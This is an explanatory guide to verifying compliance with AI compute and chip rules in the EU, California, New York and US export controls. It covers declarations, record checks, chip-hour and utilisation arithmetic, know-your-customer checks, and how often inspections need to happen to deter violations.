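# Verifying compliance with AI compute and hardware rules that rely on self-declaration and inspection

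## What the rules require and who checks them

Compute rules are laws and licence conditions that regulate artificial intelligence through its chips, the data centres that house them, and the amount of computation used to make a model. The European Union, California and New York have passed such laws, and the United States attaches conditions to exports of advanced chips. Most of these rules rely on a declaration, a signed statement in which an operator, exporter or developer describes its own chips, computing or compliance. The operator is the company that owns or runs the chips or the data centre. The verifier checks the declaration, and may be a regulator, an accredited auditor, an exporter or another state. A verifier can also conduct an inspection, a visit in person or by video to compare a site with what the company declared, though the rules provide for this much less often than a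 newcomer might expect.

### Chips, data centres and training compute

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that performs very many multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of an AI model's work. The data centres behind advanced models hold tens of thousands of these chips, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how companies that rent out computing could help regulators. Building such a data centre costs a great deal up front, so many developers rent capacity from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google (cloud computing), while others run their own. This affects checking because a second company holds billing and usage data when a developer rents, whereas every record comes from the company under scrutiny when it owns the data centre.

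During training, a developer adjusts a model's numerical parameters using a large body of data. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single calculation on two decimal numbers. The total for a model is its training compute. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips and each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a round figure for illustration. Together they do 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in EU law, after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The thresholds in California and New York are ten times higher, so reaching them would take ten times as many chips or ten times as long.

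Regulators took up compute because the other ingredients of AI are hard to get hold of. Data and algorithms copy easily and leave little trace. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of twenty proposed hardware mechanisms, gives the usual three reasons for preferring compute:

- It is detectable, since large training runs need physical sites that draw a lot of power.
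- It is excludable: a government can keep chips from a buyer through export controls and licences.
- It is quantifiable, because a count of operations gives a measurable (if rough) proxy for what a model can do.

In *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board says that frontier models depend on compute, and that the amount they use has roughly doubled every six months over the past decade. It also says that the supply of compute is concentrated, with TSMC of Taiwan making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

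Verifiers should be most suspicious of the word "quantifiable". Operations can be counted in principle, but on-chip meters that an outsider could trust do not yet exist as working products. Ansari lists them among the mechanisms that still need research and development, and notes that the counters already in Nvidia's H100 chip are meant for debugging and can be changed through firmware. Regulators therefore receive a number that the developer calculated itself.

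The thresholds are also weak because they are fixed while AI models use more and more compute. Ansari reports that the compute behind leading models grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. With growth like that, a fixed threshold soon covers many more models than its drafters intended. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it periodically.

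### Three kinds of rule

Compute rules fall into three kinds, and the kind determines what evidence a verifier needs.

Some rules require a company to report when a training run crosses a compute threshold. Verifiers then have to establish how much compute was used, which means checking that the company's declaration is both correct and complete. A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it includes everything the company had to declare. A developer that accurately reports one run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP but omits another reportable run has filed a correct but incomplete declaration, and no amount of checking the reported run will reveal the omitted one.

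Other rules, of which US export controls are the main example, limit where chips may go and who may use them. The verifier of these rules wants to know where the chips physically are and who logs in to them, and both can change any day after the sale. An exporter's statement about end use is therefore partly a prediction of what others will do. Diversion is the movement of controlled chips to a place, user or use that the government did not authorise.

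Finally, security and safety rules require companies to write and follow a risk policy, protect a model's parameters from theft, and report serious incidents. These rules often use compute only to determine which companies they cover. Checking compliance requires evidence of how a company behaves, and counting chips provides little of it.

A single law can combine different kinds of requirements. The EU's AI Act combines a compute report with safety duties, and the US export rule of January 2026 combines limits on chips with security conditions at the receiving data centre.

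### What each regime requires

The table covers four regimes as of October 2026. The EU row is based on the European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose AI models and, for the fines, on Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary. The California row is based on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and the New York row on the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the January 2026 print of the bill that rewrote the state's RAISE Act. The last row is based on *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers US export controls.

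| Regime | What the company declares | To whom and when | Who may check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models above 10^25 FLOP | That the model meets or will meet the threshold; compute and energy records on request | European Commission, within two weeks | The Commission's AI Office, through document requests and model evaluations | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
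| California SB 53, models above 10^26 operations | Safety framework, report on each new model, summaries of internal risk assessments, incidents; no compute figure | Own website; Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and within 15 days for incidents | No inspection power; the Attorney General may sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, same threshold, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same, plus a statement of owners and contacts | Own website; a new state office, every two years for the statement and within 72 hours for incidents | No inspection power in the text; the Attorney General may sue | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement |
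| US licence for H200-class chips to China or Macau | Nine certifications on supply, volume, end use, users, security and testing | BIS, with the application or before export | BIS, by any method; a US laboratory tests samples | None specific to the rule; without the certifications, a presumption of denial |

**The EU.** A provider (the Act's word for the company that puts a model on the market) must notify when it knows that a model will cross the compute threshold, which may be well before training ends. Article 52, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires "the information necessary to demonstrate that the relevant requirement has been met". This burden of proof is slightly odd, because the company must itself document that the duty applies to it. A company that puts its model just under the threshold, at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, files no notification, and these cases are the hard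 ones for a verifier.

The Commission's guidance treats a model as general-purpose from about 10^23 FLOP if it can generate language, images or video. Providers of such models must keep technical documentation that covers computational resources and energy consumption, and the AI Office can request it. If a provider claims to be just under 10^25 FLOP, the Office would at least get a figure and some of the calculations behind it. Providers of free and open-source models below the systemic-risk class are exempt from keeping this documentation, but they must publish the model's parameters and architecture, which outsiders can use to try to estimate its training compute.

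Until August 2026, all this depended on goodwill. The AI Office received information and held technical compliance dialogues, as the European Commission describes the first year. Since 2 August, the Office can compel providers to cooperate, starting with information requests. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls these requests the foundation of the enforcement structure, because providers now face fines for incomplete or misleading answers as well as for not answering. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it may evaluate the model itself, and the Commission may appoint independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. Access can extend to source code. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August, summarised on the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing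 Act* page, sets out how providers must grant that access and how fining proceedings run.

These powers are strong, but they are mainly for examining the model, and what a model can do is poor evidence of how many operations went into it. Checking the notification duty therefore depends almost entirely on compute records. Timing also limits the powers. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and the EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

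The California and New York laws share most of their wording. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and both count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further rounds of training on a finished model) towards that total. Neither requires developers to report the total, so outsiders who want to know whether a company is covered must estimate the figure or take the company's word. The California Legislature seems to have seen the problem, since it told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions by January 2027, aiming for ones "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

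The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which is one with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. Smaller developers above the compute threshold must still provide a basic report on each new model and report critical safety incidents, but the civil penalties in both laws apply only to large developers. In California, a smaller company that trains a covered model and publishes nothing breaks the law but does not face that penalty.

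SB 53 provides for no inspectors, so it relies on other people to notice a breach. It protects employees who assess or manage safety risks if they report a violation or a serious danger, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as confidentiality permits. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so a court could obtain it later. False statements are also punishable, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. That exception gives companies a fair amount of room to defend statements that turn out to be false.

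New York requires a little more paperwork. According to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul has signed the bill, which creates an office in the Department of Financial Services whose costs are shared by large developers. Those developers must file a disclosure statement that covers names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, but not chips. Under the New York State Senate's text, the office may also consider additional reporting requirements by regulation, so New York could probably require compute figures without a new statute.

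The penalties differ by orders of magnitude. The EU's 3% exceeds its €15 million floor once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion risks €600 million. California's ceiling for the same company is $1 million per violation. New York's daily fine for a missing or false disclosure statement adds up to $365,000 over a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue at which the duty begins.

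**US export licences.** An exporter of controlled chips applies to BIS and states what the goods are, who will receive them and what they will be used for. BIS applies a presumption of denial to most advanced chips bound for China. In January 2026 it moved chips to case-by-case review if their total processing performance (operations per second, weighted by the bit length of each operation) is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. To qualify for this review, the exporter must make nine "certifications". Most of these are really declarations, because the exporter makes them about itself and its customer without any authorised body having examined anything. The certifications differ considerably in who can know whether they are true.

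- Three concern the exporter's own business. It gives the chip's specifications and the number of units shipped to US customers. It certifies that exports will not delay US orders or divert factory capacity from them. And it shows that the processing power sent to China and Macau stays at or below 50% of what it has shipped to US customers in the same product, so 200,000 units sold at home would allow 100,000 abroad.
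- Five concern other people. The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military or weapons uses. It passes on the recipient's procedures for screening customers, describes the recipient's physical security, and lists intended remote users with ties to any of eight places, among them China, Russia and Iran. Where the recipient rents out computing, the exporter also verifies that it will not pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users. Much of this the exporter can learn only from the recipient.
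- The ninth is a commitment that an independent laboratory will review every shipment before export.

The laboratory test is the only check in the table in which an outsider routinely measures hardware. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the work there, and hold no stake in any party to the deal. It may test a representative sample from a batch of its own choosing, and it confirms that speed, memory and interconnect figures are at or below those in the application. The test shows what the chips are when they ship, but not where they are later or who uses them.

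For the rest, BIS says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications, using any methods it considers appropriate. It doesn't specify how often it will check, how large a sample it will use, or which elements are relevant. Because the rule sets no standard for these checks, anyone judging whether BIS verified a particular licence would need to ask what it did in that case.

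### Executive Order 14110

The US federal government briefly required companies to report compute. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports from developers who trained models above a set threshold and from cloud providers that hosted clusters above 10^20 operations per second with fast internal networking. A cluster running continuously at exactly that speed would reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in under twelve days. Heim and colleagues, writing while the order was in force, report that it also required cloud providers to identify foreign customers and to report when those customers trained highly capable models. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025.

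The order still matters as a precedent. Ansari argues that it showed compute reporting to be administratively workable and cloud reporting to be feasible, but concedes that nobody had tested whether the reports would be accurate and complete if a company tried to evade the requirements. The concession matters more than the argument, because fifteen months in which companies could file reports is evidence that reports are easy to file, but little evidence that they were true.

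### Reported figures without a technical check

Ansari reported in April 2026 that the EU, US and UK approaches all rely on compute figures that companies report themselves. (The UK's AI Security Institute evaluates models before release by agreement with developers, not under a statutory duty.) None of the three approaches had an independent technical means of confirming that a reported figure was accurate or that a developer had disclosed every relevant run. They also could not rule out that a company had stayed under a threshold by spreading training across reporting boundaries, or by distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one.

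The texts support the finding, with two adjustments. For the United States, the finding if anything understates the problem, because Ansari's American example is the revoked order, and the state laws that now apply do not require a compute figure. In the EU, the law has changed since April. The August changes let the AI Office demand documents and penalize misleading answers, but they do not provide a way to measure compute. The laboratory test in the export rule is independent and technical, but it measures a chip's specifications, not how much training anyone did.

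Heim and colleagues had made a related complaint two years earlier. They wrote that the EU and US approaches had not developed practical ways to gather evidence, such as robust spot-checks (randomised inspections). They also thought self-reports might become less reliable as companies' incentives to obscure results grew.

### Why regulators rely on declarations

Given all this, self-declaration can look like negligence. There are decent reasons for it.

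The most obvious advantage of self-declaration is its low cost. BIS estimates that its general licence application takes 29.7 minutes and expects about 100 more applications a year under the new rule. The time estimate is surely too low for an exporter that has to collect a foreign data centre's list of remote users, because it is for a standard form that long predates the nine certifications. But even if the paperwork takes many times longer, it costs far less than sending engineers to a site.

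Short deadlines also favour declarations. The EU requires notification within two weeks and New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, and even a well-staffed agency would find it difficult to arrange a data centre visit in that time. Often only the company has the information by then. For example, a developer's planning documents can show that a training run will cross 10^25 FLOP next month, which a regulator could not otherwise see.

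Another problem is the shortage of people who could do the checking. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says one advantage of hardware-based checks is that they would not depend on an auditor's capacity to oversee AI uses that will be "increasingly large-scale and numerous". It also expects sophisticated on-chip verification to take a few years to develop and spread, and suggests starting with self-reporting and with audit trails that cryptography makes hard to falsify.

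Companies' main argument against inspection is that it could expose trade secrets, and the concern is reasonable. Even basic facts about location or computing capacity can reveal strategically sensitive information, a problem the Board calls the "transparency-security tradeoff". An inspector walking through a data centre sees more than the rule requires the company to disclose, whereas a declaration can be limited to the relevant facts.

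A signed statement also commits the company to a version of events, which an unannounced visit would not. Under the EU and California laws, a false statement is itself a violation, so a verifier who can prove the falsehood need not prove any underlying harm. How much this deters lying depends on the size of the fine and the chance of being caught. The UN brief that recommends starting with self-reporting also warns that it does not replace external oversight.

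## Checking a declaration against records

A verifier can prove a declaration false only if it contains specific claims. "We comply with the AI Act" is too vague to disprove. "Between March and May we trained one model on 10,000 chips at our site in Finland, using 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP" contains at least five claims that could be false, and other organizations have records relevant to most of them. A verifier should therefore break the rule into claims this specific before asking for any documents.

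### From a rule to testable claims

Some claims concern correctness and others completeness, and they need different evidence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper on how states could check each other's AI development, divide each half again. That makes four subgoals, which apply to compute use on the scale of thousands of high-end chips running for months:

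- **1.A** The declared uses happened as declared. If a developer says it trained a certain model on certain data, it really did so.
- **1.B** Those uses comply with the rule. An honest declaration can still describe a violation, such as a model that went into service without a required approval.
- **2.A** Nobody used the declared chips for anything large that the declaration omits.
- **2.B** There are no undeclared clusters, either inside known data centres or at sites nobody has reported.

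A company that wants to hide a run will choose the subgoal where it is least likely to be caught. The scheme's detection probability (the chance that it finds a violation that exists) is therefore roughly that of its weakest subgoal. If a regulator would catch 90% of violations under each of the first three subgoals and 10% under 2.B, the scheme's detection probability is about 10%, and raising 1.A to 99% would leave it almost unchanged.

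Baker and colleagues point out an exception, in which a developer takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP from unreported hours at a declared site and another 6 × 10^24 from an undeclared site. The total exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, though neither part does alone. They propose setting a lower threshold for each subgoal, such as half the overall figure, which would catch both parts here.

They also separate declarations of ownership (which clusters a company has) from declarations of use (what ran on them). Subgoal 2.A needs both, because a verifier can't account for all of a cluster's time without knowing its size. But their scheme assumes far more disclosure than verifiers get today. Companies would declare model weights, data and code, and the verifier would examine them through technology that keeps them confidential. With ordinary business records, a verifier can verify a fair amount under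 1.A and 2.A but very little under 2.B, because a company that hides a data centre will also hide the invoices for it.

For export rules, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a guide from the think tank IAPS, distinguishes end-location (whether the chips are where they are allowed to be), end-user (who acquires them or has access to them) and end-use (what the computing power is for). A shipment can pass one of these tests and fail another. If 2,000 chips sit in the declared hall in Malaysia, but the tenant renting them belongs to a Chinese parent company that the exporter never named, the shipment passes the end-location test and fails the end-user test. A verifier who checked only the address and wrote "end use confirmed" would be wrong, because the address check confirms only the end-location.

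### Which records to ask for

The best records for checking a declaration are those that outside parties make for their own purposes. An operator's own inventory mostly repeats its declaration. Suppliers and utilities issue invoices and bills to get paid, so an operator would usually need their help to falsify one.

Invoices and the supplier's shipping lists show how many chips the operator bought, and serial numbers let a verifier match individual chips as well as totals. A verifier can look for serial numbers that are on the supplier's list but missing from the operator's inventory, and for serial numbers that appear in two operators' inventories. Even a perfect match proves only that the operator bought the chips and kept the list, since it could have resold the chips afterward.

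A chip-hour is one chip allotted to one user for one hour. Cloud providers already record chip-hours, along with chip types, network layout, power draw and bandwidth. Ansari rates this data as usable for monitoring today, but each provider has data only on its own customers. For developers that own their data centres, the nearest equivalent is the log kept by the software that assigns jobs to chips, and the developer controls that log.

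Counting chip-hours is also the best way to check, without visiting the site, whether a declaration is complete. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. If the declared training run took 7.2 million, the operator has to account for the other 14.4 million, which may have gone to other customers, smaller experiments, answering users' queries, repairs or idle time. If 7 million remain unexplained, the cluster could have run a second training run of nearly the same size.

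**Power bills** are coarser evidence. Ansari notes that power use alone cannot separate AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study measures how often a power-based test raises a false alarm. Checking a declared site is easier, because the verifier only needs to see whether its power use fits the declared chips. Malaysia may soon provide the figures to do this. Its trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If a site imported 10,000 chips that draw 1.4 kilowatts each, it should draw about 14 megawatts when busy. If it steadily draws 5 megawatts, some of the chips are idle or somewhere else. If it draws 25 megawatts, it probably has equipment missing from its import list.

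**Network records.** Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so heavy traffic across a whole cluster is evidence against a claim that the cluster ran many small, unrelated jobs. Login IP addresses give some idea of who the users are, but a user can connect through another country.

Avellar suggests that exporters compare a customer's declared end use with public information about its business. If a company registered two months ago orders 4,000 chips for weather modelling, the order warrants at least a phone call. This check costs little, which matters because BIS is short of money. Avellar expects that even the $450 million requested for BIS for fiscal year 2027 would not close the gap, and so favours checks that exporters can do themselves. Such a check can be worth having even if it can be evaded, as long as it makes evasion more expensive.

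### Know-your-customer checks

A know-your-customer check establishes who a customer is and who stands behind it. The model comes from banking, where it relies partly on self-declaration. US banks must identify anyone who owns 25% or more of a corporate customer, plus one person who controls it, according to The National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* (2026). Banks must verify these people's identities, but they may accept the customer's word about who owns the company unless they know of facts that cast doubt on it. If five investors hold 20% each, the bank doesn't have to identify any of them as owners.

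For cloud computing, Ansari describes checks on a customer's owners, key staff and stated purpose. Egan and Heim, whom Ansari cites, propose that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at code or data. If a reportable run needs 6.9 million chip-hours and the warning is set at half of that, a customer who uses one provider triggers it at about 3.5 million, but one who splits the run evenly among three providers uses 2.3 million at each and triggers no warning unless the providers share their totals.

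Timing is another limit. Avellar recommends software that searches company filings for concealed links to restricted entities, but only as a screen before export. It cannot serve as ongoing monitoring, so it would miss a change in the customer's ownership the week after delivery.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

For a long time, these checks mattered less because Chinese companies that US export controls kept from buying advanced chips could often rent them in a third country. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

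The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule meant to close the gap, took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides or will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

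"Significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance, or about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited by The Vanguard USA. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 750 chips would need more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the limit is much stricter than the thresholds for training runs. It is also easier to check because it applies to capacity, which a verifier can read from a rental contract or an allocation record without estimating how heavily the chips were used.

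Data centres that share workloads and data as a unified whole are counted together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) flags the method of aggregation as an issue for public comment. A verifier would want to know, for instance, whether two unrelated Chinese tenants with 400 chips each would together constitute a violation.

The biggest change for verifiers is that an exporter can no longer protect itself by not asking about a data centre's customers. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). BIS expects an exporter to show that it lacked knowledge by keeping records of the data centre's own customer checks, including whether people or companies from the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or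 control those customers. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that if the data centre cannot or will not answer, the exporter has a red flag to resolve before shipping. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) goes further and reads the rule as presuming knowledge in that case.

A data centre's owner or operator also needs a licence if, after the sale, the data centre starts serving restricted companies above the limit. Owners or operators of data centres that were already doing so before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

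All this is still a chain of declarations. The tenant tells the data centre who its owners are, the data centre tells the exporter, and the exporter keeps the answer on file for BIS. The chain can be long, because the rule also covers a tenant that trains or supplies models for a restricted company. Suppliers and operators may need to know about their customers' customers, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give them that information. A verifier should ask to see what the data centre collected from its tenants rather than rely on the exporter's summary, which is two steps removed from the facts.

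The rule also exempts computing used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or posts to show people. A company must file with BIS to use the exemption, but no ownership record can confirm that the computing is used exclusively for that purpose. BIS's legal authority for the rule may also be uncertain. WilmerHale observes that BIS had advocated new legislation on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed Congress to grant the power it now asserts.

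The rule does create one useful new record, a monthly report from exporters. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent if the exporter files these reports. Each report must give the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its processing performance, the quantity and the date. The National Law Review's list of required fields does not include serial numbers. If that list is complete, BIS can use the reports to check monthly totals against a data centre's inventory, but not to track a particular chip.

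### Telling training from other work

A billing record shows how long a customer held its chips, but not whether the customer used them to train a model or to run a finished one for its users. Heim and colleagues think cloud providers can probably tell which from data they already have, without reading anyone's code. Answering finer questions, such as what training data a customer used, would require access to the code and data, or cryptographic evidence that providers cannot yet offer.

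Ansari reports that classifiers, programs that learn to sort cases into types, have identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power consumption, network bandwidth and the activity of each chip's cores. The result covers ten model architectures, and the classifiers learned from data such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which comes from a university's computing cluster. Ansari says the method is deployable only in cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested it on customers who deliberately disguise training as other work, and accuracy falls when a customer spreads training across providers.

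Even without evasion, a classifier that is 95% accurate can be wrong about most of the jobs it flags if training runs are rare. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training runs, and the classifier is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It would flag 19 of the training runs and 49 of the other 980 jobs, so only 28% of its flags would be correct. A verifier could sensibly use such a tool to decide whose logs to read first, but a flag is far from enough evidence for an accusation.

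### Calculating compute and energy

Once a verifier knows that a job was training, the threshold question is arithmetic:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a run actually achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second each take about 29 days to perform 10^25 FLOP, or 6.9 million chip-hours. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, the run uses about 9,700 megawatt-hours.

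Invoices can confirm how many chips were used, billing records can confirm the hours, and the manufacturer's data sheet can confirm the peak speed. The utilisation figure comes from the developer. The table shows how utilisation affects the total compute of a run that lasted exactly 30 days according to the records, and then how it affects the time a run takes to reach the EU threshold.

| Assumed utilisation | Compute in 30 days (FLOP) | Days to reach 10^25 FLOP | Energy to reach 10^25 FLOP (MWh) |
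|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.8 × 10^24 | 38.6 | 13,000 |
| 35% | 9.1 × 10^24 | 33.1 | 11,100 |
| 38% | 9.8 × 10^24 | 30.5 | 10,200 |
| 40% | 1.04 × 10^25 | 28.9 | 9,700 |
| 45% | 1.17 × 10^25 | 25.7 | 8,600 |
| 50% | 1.30 × 10^25 | 23.1 | 7,800 |

The 30-day run crosses the threshold at 38.6% of the chips' peak speed. A developer that uses 40% in its calculation must notify, but one that uses 38% need not, although their invoices and chip-hours are identical. The verifier also needs to know which peak the percentage refers to. Many chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so 40% of the 16-bit peak is about 20% of the 8-bit peak.

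For now, a power bill is useful mainly for ruling out some compute totals. Chips draw more power when they work harder, but the table holds the draw at 1.4 kilowatts. Baker and colleagues list estimating a workload's best achievable utilisation, and the power use that goes with it, among the open research challenges. If the whole site used 5,000 megawatt-hours during the run, that is enough for about 3.6 million chip-hours at full draw. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would then have taken 78% utilisation, so the developer's claim to be under the threshold is fairly safe. A bill for 10,000 megawatt-hours is consistent with a total above or below the threshold.

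A second check estimates training compute from the model's architecture and training data. For a typical language model, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens would therefore need about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. At peak speed, 10,000 chips would perform 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days, so the implied utilisation is 37%, which is believable. If the same calculation gave 15%, the developer either wasted most of its cluster's capacity or left some training out of its declaration. Hardware failures and restarts could explain the low figure, but the developer should have to support any such explanation with logs.

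### Estimates just under a threshold

Nobody has published enough compute declarations to show whether developers bias their assumptions in their own favour. Air permits for data centres in Texas are a reasonable comparison, because companies there also make their own estimates and avoid scrutiny if those estimates are low enough. Simon (2026) investigated these permits for the news organisation Floodlight in *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used*. Companies with low estimated emissions can get minor permits, which require no environmental study, public notice or comment period.

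At least 38 Texas data centres have obtained minor permits for on-site power since 2024, covering more than 2,100 backup diesel generators, according to *Texas Is Fast Tracking AI Data Center Construction Using a Permitting Loophole*, republished by Truthout. More than half submitted estimates of nitrogen oxide emissions just below the level that would have triggered public input and a fuller review. A Vantage data centre near San Antonio received permission to emit 99.8 tons a year, against a threshold of 100. TechRadar's *AI data centers in Texas are using a permit* reports that CyrusOne estimated 249.1 tons for its site in Whitney, where the threshold was 250. The state's environmental regulator did not answer specific questions from the news outlet Floodlight, but said it issues only permits that comply with the applicable rules.

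Floodlight looked at data centres with minor permits, so the estimates were bound to fall below the thresholds, but that doesn't explain how close they came. The margin at Whitney was 0.4%, and nobody can predict a year of diesel emissions that precisely, so many of these companies probably started from the threshold and worked backwards.

A company can honestly work backwards from a threshold by buying fewer generators or limiting their running hours to stay under it, and regulators often want thresholds to have that effect. Truthout notes that actual emissions are usually lower than the estimates, which makes simple understatement less likely. The clustering is decent evidence that the threshold influenced the figures, but it does not show that any particular figure is false. A single estimate of 249.1 tons, with no others near it, would show very little.

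Splitting a project across several applications is a more serious worry than rounding. In 2014, a Houston tank-terminal company had a permit for 24.9 tons a year under a 25-ton limit and asked for a second permit for another 24.9, which would bring its total to almost twice the limit. A reviewer at the state regulator wrote to colleagues about possible circumvention, but the company got the permit the next year, according to Texas Observer's *How Texas Commission On Environmental Quality Helps Polluters Evade Federal Law*. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, the developers obtained minor permits for 10 turbines and 62 generators, then applied the following year for 41 more turbines and 18 more generators. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, told Floodlight that this staging could violate federal policy on treating a project as a whole.

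The equivalent in compute is a developer that declares two runs of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, where the second continues training the model from the first. A verifier can catch this only by comparing the declarations and asking which model each run started from.

When a single declared figure falls just under the threshold, the verifier should find out which input the developer adjusted. If the developer planned a 30-day run but stopped after 27 days, it used fewer chip-hours, and the provider's bill will show that. But if it ran for the full 30 days and declared 38% of peak chip speed when its engineers had measured 40%, its bill will be the same as that of a developer over the threshold. The verifier should ask for the training logs, which will contain the measured speed.

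## Deciding how often to inspect and how much to sample

A developer has little reason to hand over accurate logs if it thinks nobody will ever compare them with its machines. Inspections give it a reason, but they cost money, so a verifier has to decide how many visits to make each year and how many chips to check on each visit. The arithmetic for both decisions is simple, but the inputs are much less certain because nobody seems to have measured how often an inspection of a data centre finds a violation. The figures below are therefore assumptions, to be replaced when better ones are available.

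### When a violation pays

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if its gain, G, exceeds the penalty, P, multiplied by the chance, p, that it has to pay. To deter the company, a regulator needs

p × P > G, or P > G / p

A company might gain $10 million from a violation. If the regulator has a 5% chance of inspecting the company in a given year, and an inspection has an 80% chance of finding the violation, the chance of detection is 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%. The penalty then has to exceed $10 million / 0.04 = $250 million to make the violation unprofitable on average. If the regulator also confiscates the gain, the fine only has to exceed $240 million.

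At the same 4%, California's maximum of $1 million per violation cancels a gain of only $40,000. The EU's maximum of €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion cancels a gain of €24 million. The gain here is what the company saves by breaking the rule, not the value of the model it trains. A developer that hides a run avoids some paperwork, some safety work and perhaps a few months of delay. For a company of that size, those months could easily be worth more than €24 million. But the company also risks losing customers and investors, so it stands to lose more than the fine.

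Regulators can also raise p. Doubling the yearly chance of inspection to 10% halves the necessary penalty to $125 million, while making each inspection perfect lowers it only to $200 million. Keeping durable records may cost less than either. If an inspector can still find the violation in any of five years, the chance of catching it rises to 1 − 0.96^5, or about 18%, and a penalty of $54 million is enough. This only works if the company keeps its logs for five years and cannot edit them without being detected.

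False alarms weaken deterrence, because a company that might pay a penalty even if it complies has less to lose by violating. Suppose the regulator wrongly penalises a fifth of the compliant companies it inspects. A compliant company then has a 1% chance of paying a penalty each year. Violating raises that chance by three percentage points instead of four, so the penalty has to exceed $10 million / 0.03, or $333 million. Appeals would correct some of these mistakes, but the company would still have to pay legal fees.

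### Catching a violation in progress

Some evidence lasts only as long as the violation. An inspector can see that 10,000 chips are busy this afternoon, but may have no way of telling what they did in March. If visits come at random, r times a year on average, and each has a detection probability q, the expected number of successful visits during a violation that lasts T years is r × q × T. The chance of at least one is

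1 − e^(−r × q × T)

With one visit every four years (r = 0.25), an 80% detection probability and a three-month violation (T = 0.25), the expected number of visits that detect the violation is 0.05, and the chance of at least one is 4.9%. The table gives this chance for other cases, all with an 80% detection probability. The first results column uses a 29-day violation, the time 10,000 chips needed to reach the EU threshold in the earlier example.

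| Average visits | 29-day violation | Three-month violation | One-year violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every four years | 1.6% | 4.9% | 18% |
| One a year | 6.2% | 18% | 55% |
| Four a year | 22% | 55% | 96% |
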